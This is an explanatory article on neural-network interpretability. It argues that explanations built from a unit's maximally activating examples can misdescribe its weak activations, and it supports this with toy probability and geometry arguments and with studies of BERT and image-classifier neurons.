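# Why explanations built from maximally activating examples mislead about weak activations

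## How a unit is explained from its strongest examples

Much of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network, consists of writing short, plain descriptions of small parts of the network. One part might be described as responding to legal clauses, another to Arabic script. Researchers usually arrive at a description by collecting the inputs that activate the part most strongly and looking for what those inputs share. The same part also responds less strongly to many other inputs, and the evidence suggests that the description may fit those less well than readers would assume.

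### Neurons and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a series of vectors (lists of numbers) for each one. In some of its layers the model multiplies the incoming vector **h** by a matrix of weights and passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function σ. Each of these numbers belongs to one neuron, and it is that neuron's activation on the token:

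$$a_j = \sigma(\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{w}_j)$$

where **w**ⱼ is the neuron's own column of weights. By the convention that Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, follow, a neuron has fired when this value is positive. A common choice for σ is the ReLU function, which replaces every negative number with zero.

Most neurons are harder to describe because they do not stand for a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study of a very small language model by the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

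The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept gets its own direction, a particular combination of many neurons, and the directions overlap. This works tolerably well as long as few of the concepts occur at once. Superposition may not be the only cause, though. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with a single neuron that is either on or off and four equally likely situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron comes on in only one situation, the network predicts that token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it comes on in two situations, the network always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training favours the mixed neuron because its loss is lower.

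Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo the mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network, which researchers train on vectors recorded from the first. Its encoder turns a recorded vector **x** into a much longer list of numbers **f**, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild **x** from that list:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

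$$\text{loss} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_1$$

The *W*s are weight matrices and the **b**s are constant offsets. Entry *i* of **f** is the activation of feature *i*, and column *i* of the decoder matrix is the direction that feature contributes. The reconstruction is a sum of these directions, each weighted by its feature's activation. Training averages the loss over the whole dataset. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, is λ times the sum of the activations, and it pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and focused on a run with 4,096 features.

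The number of features that stay active depends on λ, and nobody has found a value that is plainly right. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no kink in the curve to suggest a natural choice. Another common design, described by Peng, Movva and colleagues in *Position* (2026), drops the penalty and keeps only the *K* largest activations on each input. A feature with a small positive value is then set to zero if *K* others are larger. So the amount of weak activity to explain depends partly on the autoencoder's design.

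A feature, like a neuron, has an activation value on every token, and someone still has to find out what that value tracks. Here, "unit" means either a feature or a neuron.

### The labelling procedure

The usual procedure became routine at large scale in 2023 with OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which used GPT-4 to write explanations of all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. The basic steps are as follows.

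1. Run a large body of text through the model and record the unit's activation on every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used 10 million tokens of web text.
2. Rank the tokens by activation and keep the top 10 to 20, each with some of the surrounding text. These are the unit's top examples.
3. Show them to a person or, more often now, to a second language model, with the activating tokens marked.
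4. Ask for a short phrase that covers what the examples have in common.
5. Store the phrase as the unit's explanation.

The research group EleutherAI illustrates the third step with three snippets whose marked words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". Most readers would write "idioms" as the explanation and move on to the next unit.

Many of these labels are published on Neuronpedia, a public website where users can search more than 50 million units by the wording of their explanations. Its entry for one feature of the model Llama 3.1 8B has two explanations. One is "sentences that explain the purpose of a document". The other is longer, refers to instructional text and transitions between sections, and comes from a method whose name ends in "top20". The entry lists 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens in total, and shows the feature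 as active on 0.046 percent of tokens. That is roughly 1,450 active tokens, so twenty examples are between one and two percent of them.

Lin (2025), the founder of Neuronpedia, writes in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that such a label is meant to let people understand a unit quickly without reading its top activations. Lin also admits that automatic labels are often wrong. Neuronpedia's newer method, *np_max-act-logits*, still relies on the strongest activations. It gives the labelling model 24 tokens around the maximum activation, together with the ten output tokens that the unit promotes most. The extra information can help a good deal. For one feature, the older method produced the label "citation numbers", while the new one produced "say 8" because the token after the peak was always that digit.

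Some researchers also include weaker activations. Bricken and colleagues gave their labelling model 49 examples per feature, of which ten came from the top of the range, two from each lower slice, and five from random text; the other ten showed the top activating tokens in different contexts. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes sampling from across the whole distribution as typical. But Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, still describe summarising top examples as a prominent approach. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, labels its features this way, but cautions that the labels are "brief interpretability anchors" and not definitive names. Top examples can also influence methods that don't use them directly. Meng and colleagues train a language model to describe a feature from its decoder direction,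 without example texts, but the descriptions it learns to imitate are filtered Neuronpedia labels, which came from top examples.

In an older, related method from image recognition, a program changes an image step by step to raise a neuron's activation, and the researcher looks at the resulting picture. Neuroscientists do something similar when they describe a brain cell by the stimulus that makes it fire most. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, point out that the image-generating process is partly random, so one neuron can yield two different pictures.

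The other relative, Network Dissection, uses photographs in which people have outlined and named the objects, materials and so on. For each neuron it sets a threshold τ such that

$$P(a \geq \tau) = 0.005$$

and keeps only the image regions where the activation reaches τ, the top 0.5 percent. It then compares these regions with the outlines for every concept and picks the concept with the best overlap, measured as the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. Any activation below τ counts for exactly as much as a zero.

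### Two ways to slice the range

A feature's activation is zero on almost every token. Bricken and colleagues call the fraction of tokens with a nonzero value the feature's density, and in their study it was typically between one in a thousand and one in a million. Neurons were active more often, with an average of only 54 percent of their activations on random text being zero. For both kinds of unit, the nonzero values usually include many weak ones and a long tail of strong ones. The top examples come from the far end of that tail.

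To look beyond the strongest examples, researchers have to divide up the activation range, commonly in one of two ways. They can use activation intervals, which have equal width, or activation quantiles, which hold equal numbers of active inputs. Bricken and colleagues cut the range from zero to the maximum into eleven intervals, while EleutherAI uses ten quantiles, called deciles.

The choice between equal-width intervals and deciles makes a large difference. Suppose a unit is active on 10,000 tokens, with a maximum of 10 and values that follow an exponential curve with a mean of 1. If its range is divided into ten intervals of equal width, the lowest holds about 6,300 of the active tokens, and the five intervals above 5 hold only 67 in total. Someone who reads equal numbers of examples from each interval therefore spends half the time on less than one percent of the active tokens. Deciles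 distort in the opposite direction. The lowest covers only values from 0 to about 0.1, while the highest runs from 2.3 to 10 and holds 1,000 tokens, so the top twenty examples, which all lie above 6.2, make up only a small part of it.

Results in the two systems are therefore hard to compare. An explanation that fails in the lowest three intervals of this unit fails on 95 percent of the tokens that activate the unit, while one that fails in the lowest three deciles fails on 30 percent, all with values under 0.4.

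### Specificity and sensitivity

An explanation makes two claims at once: that the named concept is present when the unit is active, and that the unit is active when the concept is present. Specificity measures the first and sensitivity the second. One of the features that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of their training tokens and 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active. For a sample of a million tokens, and with 1,000 active tokens as an invented figure for the sake of the example, the counts would be:

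| | Arabic script | Other text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |
| Feature at zero | 490 | 998,510 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,300 | 998,700 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 1,000 tokens on which the feature is active, 810 are in Arabic script, so its specificity is 81 percent. It is active on 810 of the 1,300 Arabic tokens, so its sensitivity is 62 percent. The top twenty examples could all be in Arabic script regardless of what the other 980 active tokens were, and no list ranked by activation would include any of the 490 Arabic tokens on which the feature stays at zero.

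The table's specificity and sensitivity are what statisticians call precision and recall. In medicine, "specificity" instead means the share of healthy people who test negative. The equivalent figure here would be 99.98 percent, but almost any detector of a rare concept scores high on that measure. Some authors also swap precision and recall, because they grade the explanation as a predictor of the unit, whereas the table grades the unit as a detector of the concept. For example, EleutherAI describes a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word *stop*" covers every activation, so EleutherAI credits it with high recall and low precision. In the table's terms, it has high specificity, because the word is present whenever the feature is active, and low sensitivity, because the feature stays at zero for most occurrences of "stop".

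The same swap underlies an objection in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). Most human studies of explanations show raters only the inputs that activate a neuron most, and the paper argues that this measures only recall. In this report's terms, it measures specificity, and only for the strongest activations.

### Weak and rare

A weak activation is above zero but low in the unit's observed range, though studies set the cutoff differently. A rare activation is any activation, strong or weak, of a unit that is active on very few inputs. For example, a feature for an obscure file format might be inactive for millions of tokens and then activate near its maximum, while a polysemantic neuron might be weakly active on every other token. Weak and rare activations are easy to confuse because a short list of examples from a limited dataset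 may miss either kind. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) separates frequency from intensity in its synthetic test data, which include features with each combination of low or high frequency and low or high intensity.

The labelling procedure also fails differently for rarely active autoencoder features than for frequently active neurons. Paulo and colleagues found that in one autoencoder with 131,000 features per layer, 30 percent of the features activated no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, and 15 percent never activated at all. If a feature has only 25 recorded activations, the top twenty include most of them, even weak ones, so the problem is a lack of data. For a neuron that is active on half of all tokens, data is plentiful, but the top twenty leave out practically all of it.

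### Why researchers use top examples

The first reason for using the strongest examples is cost. Once the activations are saved, finding the top examples only requires sorting them. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million features, with 40 short examples each, costs about $200. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that checking just one explanation against every image in a dataset, with three human raters per image, would cost around $600.

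Top examples also tend to produce usable labels. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations from top examples alone were often more concise and specific, and described those examples accurately, though they missed the rest of the distribution. Sampling evenly from the deciles sometimes led the labelling model to produce a phrase so broad that it explained nothing. A wider sample therefore doesn't guarantee a better label, and a narrow label that is accurate for strong activations may be more useful than a vague one that covers everything.

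Bricken and colleagues offer a more principled defence of focusing on the strongest examples. They argue that getting the large activations right matters most because, in their one-layer model, a feature's effect on the output scores is roughly proportional to its activation. They concede that for bigger models the argument rests on heuristics. They still declined to judge their own units by top examples, because in earlier work they had seen many polysemantic neurons that seemed to stand for a single concept until someone looked at weaker activations.

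## What probability and geometry predict

Bricken and colleagues distrusted top examples because of what they had seen in real neurons, but simple arithmetic is enough to justify the same distrust before anyone inspects a network.

### A unit that responds to two concepts

Suppose a unit responds to two unrelated concepts, A and B, that never appear on the same token, and its activation is zero on all other tokens. In a million tokens of text, A appears 1,000 times and B appears 50,000 times. The unit's activations for each concept are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 10 for A and 3 for B.

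The twentieth-highest activation is then about 12, which is nine standard deviations above B's average. The top 20 are therefore all A, as are the top 500, and a competent labelling model will name the unit after A. The totals look quite different:

| | Tokens | Share of active tokens | Share of summed activation | Share of summed squared activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 1,000 | 2% | 6% | 17% |
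| Concept B | 50,000 | 98% | 94% | 83% |

The last column approximates the weight each token would have in the autoencoder's reconstruction loss if someone deleted the feature. By any of these measures, the label doesn't describe most of what the feature does.

Sampling more widely helps only if the sampling method suits the unit. Suppose A fills the upper half of a unit's activation range and B the lower half, but A makes up only a fifth of the top decile of examples and none of the others. If the labelling model sees four examples from each decile, or 40 in all, about 41 percent of such samples contain no A, and the model labels the unit as B. Equal-width intervals work better here because those in the upper half of the range contain only A.

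The label "A" is reliable for anyone who ignores activations below 7, because that cutoff keeps about 999 of the 1,000 A tokens and only one or two B tokens. The strength of the weak activations also matters. If B produced activations near 0.3 instead of 3, it would still account for 98 percent of active tokens and 60 percent of summed activation, but only about 4 percent of summed squared activation. Someone who cared only about reconstruction could then reasonably ignore B. But the top 20 examples look the same in both cases, and they don't show someone setting an alarm where to put the cutoff.

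### What Bayes' rule allows

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the general point. For an active token with activation *a*, the odds of A against B are

$$\frac{P(A\mid a)}{P(B\mid a)}=\frac{p(a\mid A)}{p(a\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The first ratio on the right compares how likely each concept is to produce that activation. The second compares how common the concepts are, and here it is 1 to 50. At an activation of 8, the odds favour A by about 700 to 1. At 6, they favour B by about 1,700 to 1. The odds switch just above 7, which no one could predict from the tokens at 12, because the first ratio's value at 12 doesn't constrain its value at lower activations such as 3.

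The top 20 examples make up only 0.04 percent of the unit's 51,000 active tokens. If all 20 are A, the unit's specificity for A could be anywhere from 0.04 percent, if none of the other tokens are A, to 100 percent, if all of them are. In this case it is 2 percent. A second unit could have the same top 20 but respond weakly to 50,000 fainter instances of A. Its specificity would be 100 percent, but its top examples would not distinguish it from the first unit.

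If most features in an autoencoder are known to respond to only one concept each, then 20 top examples that all show the same concept are decent evidence about what a new feature's weaker activations represent. But that knowledge about most features has to come from measuring how specific real features are at low activation.

A larger corpus makes the problem worse because the top 20 tokens move further into the tail, while a random sample of 20 active tokens stays equally representative. Out of ten million tokens, 20 are the top 0.0002 percent. For the invented unit, the lowest activation in the top 20 is about 12.1 in a million tokens and about 14.1 in a billion. Tokens with activations that high are unusual even for A. If A is legal language, they might all be copies of one contract template, and the label would be too narrow even for A. Researchers need large corpora to find any examples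 for rarely active units, so the sensible remedy is to save a random sample of active tokens alongside the top list.

### Why one direction picks up two concepts

So far, the unit's response to both concepts has been an assumption. Geometry supplies a reason for it. A neuron or feature computes its activation by projecting the model's internal state onto a direction of its own. Suppose that concepts A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the unit's direction is tilted 20 degrees from A towards B. If the concepts are present with strengths *a* and *b*, the reading is

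$$r = a\cos 20^\circ + b\sin 20^\circ \approx 0.94\,a + 0.34\,b$$

A strong B, with *b* = 10, and a faint A, with *a* = 3.6, both give an activation of 3.4, so we can't tell them apart from the activation alone. No cutoff separates the concepts if A is sometimes faint. The tilt is also easy to miss, since the unit's direction still has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with A's. If both concepts were equally strong, a tilt of only 17 degrees would give the invented unit's 10-to-3 ratio.

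Training can produce such tilts. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders with too few active features mix correlated concepts, even in a toy model whose true directions are perpendicular. The sign of the correlation determines the sign of the mixing, so the direction learned for A tilts towards concepts that often accompany A.

Some overlap is unavoidable in superposition because a space cannot hold more perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of five directions in a plane, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring concepts are both present at strength 1, the reading for each is 1.31. When only one is present, the reading for the other is still 0.31.

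With many concepts, the contributions add up. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, write the reading for concept *i* as

$$r_i = z_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(\boldsymbol{\phi}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\phi}_j)\,z_j$$

where *z* is the strength of each concept and **φ** its direction. The sum is interference. It can be positive or negative, and it can give a non-zero reading for a concept that is absent.

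High-dimensional spaces keep the individual overlaps small. As Levine explains, the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. There is a floor, however. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a lower bound on the total squared overlap among *d* directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions:

$$\sum_{i\neq j}(\boldsymbol{\phi}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\phi}_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m}$$

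In Bricken and colleagues' main run, which has 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, the typical overlap between directions is at least 0.04. If twenty other concepts are present at strength 10, with overlaps of mixed sign, the interference on a typical direction is a little under 2. An activation of 10 is well above that level, but an activation of 2 could be entirely interference. This is a reasonable argument for paying less attention to weak activations, but it is also an argument against giving them the same label as strong ones.

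The nonlinear step after the projection removes some of the interference. Shi and colleagues consider three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present, the readings for the other two are negative, and a ReLU sets both to zero, so recovery is perfect. A negative offset also removes small positive interference, but it shrinks every genuine activation. The JumpReLU function described in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) avoids this shrinkage by setting values below a threshold to zero and leaving larger ones unchanged, but it removes genuine weak activations below the threshold along with the noise.

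Vafaii and colleagues analyze a model in which each concept is independently present or absent and the state includes some random noise. They prove that if a concept's direction overlaps another's without being parallel to it, no single projection followed by a fixed function gives the exact probability that the concept is present. The result covers most common sparse autoencoders, but not those that keep the *K* largest activations, because each feature's activity then depends on all the others.

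They illustrate this with a wet lawn, which either rain or a sprinkler could explain. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely, which makes the sprinkler less likely, even though the lawn is no wetter than before. Similarly, a reading of 3.4 on the tilted unit is good evidence of a faint A if B is known to be absent, but poor evidence if B is known to be strong. A list of one unit's examples, sorted by that unit's activation, leaves out the information about B needed to judge whether A is present.

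Overlap can also weaken the response to a concept that is fully present. Shi and colleagues review a construction by Chanin and colleagues in which concept 2 appears only together with concept 1, just as the word "short" always begins with S. The encoder for feature 1 subtracts a fraction δ of concept 2, and the decoder for feature 2 adds the missing part back. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ from 0 to 1, and the sparsity penalty falls as δ rises, so increasing δ lowers the training loss. When both concepts are present at strength 1, feature 1 has an activation of 1 − δ, which is 0.3 at δ = 0.7, even though the word begins with S. At δ = 1 the feature does not activate on such words at all, but its top examples are still as accurate as before.

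### Four readings of a weak activation

A weak activation could mean several things. A unit's top examples might all be reports of major earthquakes, while the unit is also weakly active on many other tokens.

| Reading | Typical weak examples | Observation in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| A faint or related instance of the concept | A passing mention of a tremor; a report on a volcano | Readers who don't know the activations recognise the concept in a random sample of weak examples, and deleting the mention lowers the activation |
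| A second concept | Football scores | The weak examples share a theme of their own, and even clear instances of it activate the unit only weakly |
| Interference | Assorted text with no common theme | Other active concepts, weighted by their overlaps, predict the activation, and subtracting their contributions removes it |
| A graded quantity | Reports of small earthquakes | The activation rises steadily with recorded magnitude, including within the weak range |

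How to correct the label depends on what the weak activation represents. If it is a related instance, the label should be broader. If it is a second concept, the feature needs a second label. If it is interference, it is best ignored. If it is a low value of a graded quantity, the label should name the quantity and not just its extreme, such as "earthquake magnitude" instead of "major earthquakes", and the low value is then as informative as a high one.

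A second concept and interference are not sharply distinct, because both can come from overlapping directions, with one large overlap in the first case and many small ones in the second. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when concepts are correlated, a network can arrange their directions so that interference reinforces the signal instead of adding noise. A weak response to volcanoes might then help the network represent earthquakes. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which examines why features are inactive, points out that true inactivity is also hard to distinguish from weak alignment, because so many directions are nearly perpendicular in spaces of 768 or 4,096 dimensions.

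A single weak example rarely shows whether the activation also tracks a second concept, since a football report might mention an earthquake. A random sample from the weak range is much more useful, especially if it includes tokens where the suspected second concept appears without the first. Such samples provide evidence about what the activation tracks, but testing whether the rest of the network uses it requires interventions.

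### Hard thresholds and a softer alternative

Taking the top 20 examples sets a threshold at the twentieth-highest activation and discards everything below it. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) analyse hard thresholds of this kind for image models in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. They start from the distribution of natural images, *p*, and a unit's activation on each image, *s*(*x*). In their view, the images used to explain a unit should activate it strongly but otherwise differ as little as possible from ordinary images. They quantify this difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

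They identify two statistical problems with keeping only the images where *s*(*x*) exceeds a threshold *m*. The first, boundary bias, is that the selected images tend to crowd just above the threshold when strong activations are rare. For the exponential unit from the previous section, the top twenty examples start at 6.2, and about half of them would fall between 6.2 and 6.9, although the maximum is near 10. The second, threshold instability, is that raising the threshold even slightly makes the KL divergence from the old selection to the new one infinite, provided that any images lie between the two thresholds. KL divergence is infinite whenever the first distribution allows something that the second rules out, so an infinite value doesn't imply a large change. But even a small change can alter which examples a reader sees.

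Zhou and colleagues propose to reweight the images instead of cutting any off:

$$q_\beta(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}$$

Here β sets how strongly the selection favours high activations, and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting. Zhou and colleagues prove that, among all distributions that reach a given average activation, the tilted one has the smallest KL divergence from the distribution of natural images.

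If activations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, a threshold at 4 selects examples with an average activation of 5. Tilting with β = 0.8 gives the same average but draws 55 percent of its examples from below 4. In the invented two-concept unit, where A's activation is exactly 10 and B's is exactly 3, a threshold can select either all the active tokens, of which 2 percent are A, or only the A tokens. Tilting with β = 0.56 gives half A and half B, so a reader would see both.

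In Zhou and colleagues' two-dimensional toy test, tilting helped only modestly. At the highest activation level, 1.9 percent of the probability above the threshold lay in a thin band next to it without tilting, compared with 0.8 percent with it. At the lowest level, the figures were nearly equal. Tilting still favours strong activations. On a finite dataset, a large enough β selects only the highest-scoring images, so seeing the weak range also requires trying small values of β.

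In one example, Zhou and colleagues used the activation of a feature in the image model DINOv3 to steer an image generator, producing pictures at increasing activation levels. At lower activations, the pictures mostly showed green, court-like surfaces with line markings, and a ball was often faint or missing. As the activation rose, a tennis ball came to dominate the pictures, while the surroundings became more varied. An explanation based on the images with the highest activations would be "tennis ball", which omits the court.

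The example is a single feature, offered as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such shifts are. The pictures also depend partly on the generator. When Zhou and colleagues substituted one trained only on faces, the quality of their explanations dropped. Courts and tennis balls usually appear together, so the court could be part of a broader tennis concept or a second concept that training has mixed in. Testing the feature on photographs of empty courts, and of tennis balls far from any court, would help distinguish these two possibilities.

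### When top examples are enough

Top examples are a reliable guide to weak activations if only one concept activates the unit, if more of that concept always means more activation, and if interference stays well below the weakest activation we want to interpret. Removing B from the invented unit would satisfy the first condition, since every active token would then be A. The second condition excludes units that respond most to a middle value. For example, a unit that peaks for temperatures near freezing would be weakly active on both −20 °C and 20 °C, but its top examples would include neither. The third condition depends on how crowded the space is and how many concepts are present at once.

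When all three conditions hold, the explanation has high specificity at every level above the interference, though its sensitivity could still be poor. The top examples alone cannot confirm that the conditions hold, but a rough check takes only a few randomly chosen active tokens. In the invented unit, five such tokens would include no A nine times out of ten.

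## Neurons inspected across their whole range

An invented unit illustrates how top examples might mislead, but we have to inspect trained networks to find out whether they behave that way. Between 2021 and 2024, several groups looked beyond the short list of top examples for ordinary neurons, mostly in image classifiers, and others have since done so in language models. The earliest of these studies addressed a separate problem, because it varied the text rather than the part of the activation range.

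### One neuron, four corpora

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They ran 624,712 sentences through it, drawn from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and a sample of online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 numbers that the final layer computes for the marker at the start of the input, and treated each number as a neuron.

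The sentences that most activated neuron 221 followed different patterns in different datasets. In the Quora set they asked about the meaning of songs, which at first made the neuron look easy to explain. In one of the Wikipedia sets they began with a date and described a historical event, and in the novels they described somebody taking an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

To find out how common this was, the team showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated one of 25 randomly chosen neurons, others contained those that most activated one of 33 random directions (arbitrary mixtures of neurons), and 29 sets were random draws. Two people judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether it was a random draw. Both found a shared pattern in 80 percent of the neuron sets, 82 percent of the direction sets, and 14 percent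 of the random draws. But the patterns changed with the corpus, and the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

The result for random directions is more troubling. If the top ten examples for an arbitrary mixture of neurons share a clear theme as often as those for a single neuron, such a theme is poor evidence of a meaningful unit.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the corpora, the geometry of BERT's internal space, and the annotators. Each corpus occupies its own region of the space, so the farthest sentences in a given direction differ from one corpus to the next. Sentences with similar meanings also lie close together, so the neighbours of the top sentence in almost any direction tend to rank highly too. The annotators differed in how many patterns they found, with one reporting 40 in 25 sets and another 23 in 40 sets. The one percent of Quora sentences that lay farthest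 from the rest filled 48 percent of all the top-ten places, but the illusion persisted without them.

The choice of corpus is a separate problem from the neglect of weak activations. Reading Quora sentences from every level of neuron 221's range would still not reveal the dates, and pooling all four corpora would not help someone understand the rest of the range if they read only the top ten sentences. The two problems overlap when one corpus's strongest activations are weaker than another's. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the corpora in pairs, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38 percent of cases. In the other 62 percent, one corpus's ten strongest sentences all activated the neuron less than any of the other's ten, so a pooled top ten would leave them out.

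The team also made one measurement across the whole range, sorting each corpus into five equal groups by activation and counting how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. Within a single corpus, 23 to 30 percent of the neuron–token pairs rose or fell steadily across the five groups, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent did so in all four corpora, though chance alone would produce almost none. So some neurons do track something steadily across their range and across corpora. The tokens that most often rose or fell steadily included "can", "is" and "are", which a reader would be unlikely to pick out as the theme of ten sentences.

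In a follow-up, *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues adjusted an artificial input step by step to raise the activation of each of 924 BERT neurons. These inputs reached 42.5 on average, while the most activating real word reached 1.3, about 3 percent of that. Compared with the artificial inputs, even the top examples are weak activations, and Baeumel and colleagues conclude that explanations based on single words are doubtful. However, the artificial inputs resemble no real words, and BERT would never receive them in normal use. For most purposes, the range observed on real text seems a better standard for judging whether an activation is strong.

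### From the top 0.1 percent to the top 5 percent

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels neurons in image classifiers using CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. It takes the 100 images that activate a neuron most and finds which of 20,000 common words fits them best. It gives every other image a weight of zero.

In an appendix, they took the most interpretable neurons in two classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and drew random images from the top 0.1, 1 and 5 percent of each neuron's activations. The labels fitted the top 0.1 percent quite well, but the top 1 and 5 percent included images of quite different things, only slightly related to the label. Colour labels fitted these wider ranges better than object labels did.

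Since these neurons had the best labels, an average neuron would probably do worse. But Oikarinen and Weng judged the images by eye, and they suggest that the poor matches may only reflect how few pictures the image set has of any one object. Arithmetic supports this explanation. The ImageNet validation set, which they used for much of their labelling, has 50,000 images, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. If a neuron responded to exactly one class, those 50 images would be its top 0.1 percent. Its top 5 percent would be 2,500 images, and at most 50 of them, or 2 percent, could show the right object. A colour is common enough to appear in all 2,500. Whether the other 2,450 images matter depends on how strongly they activate the neuron, which a percentile doesn't measure.

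The same paper has good evidence for concentrating on strong activations. In a classifier's output layer, each neuron's correct label is known because it is the name of a class. When Oikarinen and Weng compared a neuron's activations with CLIP's scores across every image, they recovered the right name for only 16 percent of ResNet-50's output neurons, compared with 95 percent using the method based on the top 100 images. They suspect that the first measure gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Output neurons are a favourable case, though, because each is trained to respond to a single class and hidden neurons are not. Oikarinen and Weng also warn that some neurons may do different things at different activation levels, and that their labels would miss this.

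### A formula for each part of the range

Network Dissection picks the concept whose outlines best match a neuron's top 0.5 percent of activations. In 2020, Mu and Andreas replaced the single concept with a short logical formula but kept the threshold. In 2023, La Rosa and colleagues dropped the threshold and looked for a separate formula in each part of the neuron's activation range.

1. Record the neuron's activation at every position in a set of outlined photographs like those that Network Dissection uses, and discard the zeros.
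2. Sort the remaining values into five clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby values. The smallest and largest values in a cluster set the limits of a range, from τ₁ to τ₂.
3. For each range, mark the pixels where the activation falls inside it.
4. Search for the formula of up to three concepts, joined by AND, OR or AND NOT, that best matches the marked pixels.

The measure of the match is Network Dissection's overlap score, also called intersection over union, applied to one range at a time:

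$$\mathrm{IoU}(L,\tau_1,\tau_2)=\frac{\sum_{x}\lvert M_{[\tau_1,\tau_2]}(x)\cap S(x,L)\rvert}{\sum_{x}\lvert M_{[\tau_1,\tau_2]}(x)\cup S(x,L)\rvert}$$

Here *M*(*x*) is the set of marked pixels in image *x*, and *S*(*x*, *L*) is the set of pixels where formula *L* is true. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

Mu and Andreas's search took more than an hour per neuron for one range, even though it extended only the most promising formulas at each step. La Rosa and colleagues made searching five ranges practical by first computing an upper limit on each formula's score from quickly computed information, such as the sizes and bounding boxes of the outlined areas. They then skipped any formula whose limit was too low. For a single range, this reduced the number of formulas they had to score in full from about 39,700 to 129.

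Their main experiments used the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places. The table gives averages for each cluster, along with the share of ranges they call unspecialized. The last row is for a second network, DenseNet-161.

| | Cluster 1 (lowest) | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Cluster 4 | Cluster 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap score | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
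| Share of marked pixels where the formula is true | 54% | 49% | 33% | 25% | 22% |
| Unspecialized ranges, ResNet-18 | 93% | 37% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Unspecialized ranges, DenseNet-161 | 5% | 60% | 95% | 30% | 5% |

The weakest activations have the highest overlap scores in the first two rows, but the formulas for the lowest cluster are typically of the kind "black OR blue OR grey", which is true of a large part of almost any photograph. If a formula is true of 54 percent of all pixels, a range covers 34 percent of them, and the two are statistically independent, the overlap score is still 0.26. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the procedure on untrained networks, every cluster received formulas of this kind. They concluded that these are default labels, which the search returns when there is nothing to find, and they call the ranges that receive them unspecialized.

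This is some of the best evidence that very weak activations can be ignored, and the comparison with DenseNet-161 strengthens it. The layer examined there has no ReLU, so activations can be negative and values near zero fall in the middle cluster. The default labels move to the middle cluster too, which suggests that they are associated with values near zero rather than with the lowest values. Still, a default label only means that no formula of three outlined concepts did better. A neuron might track blur or lighting in its lowest range, and the search would miss this if nobody had annotated the photographs for those features.

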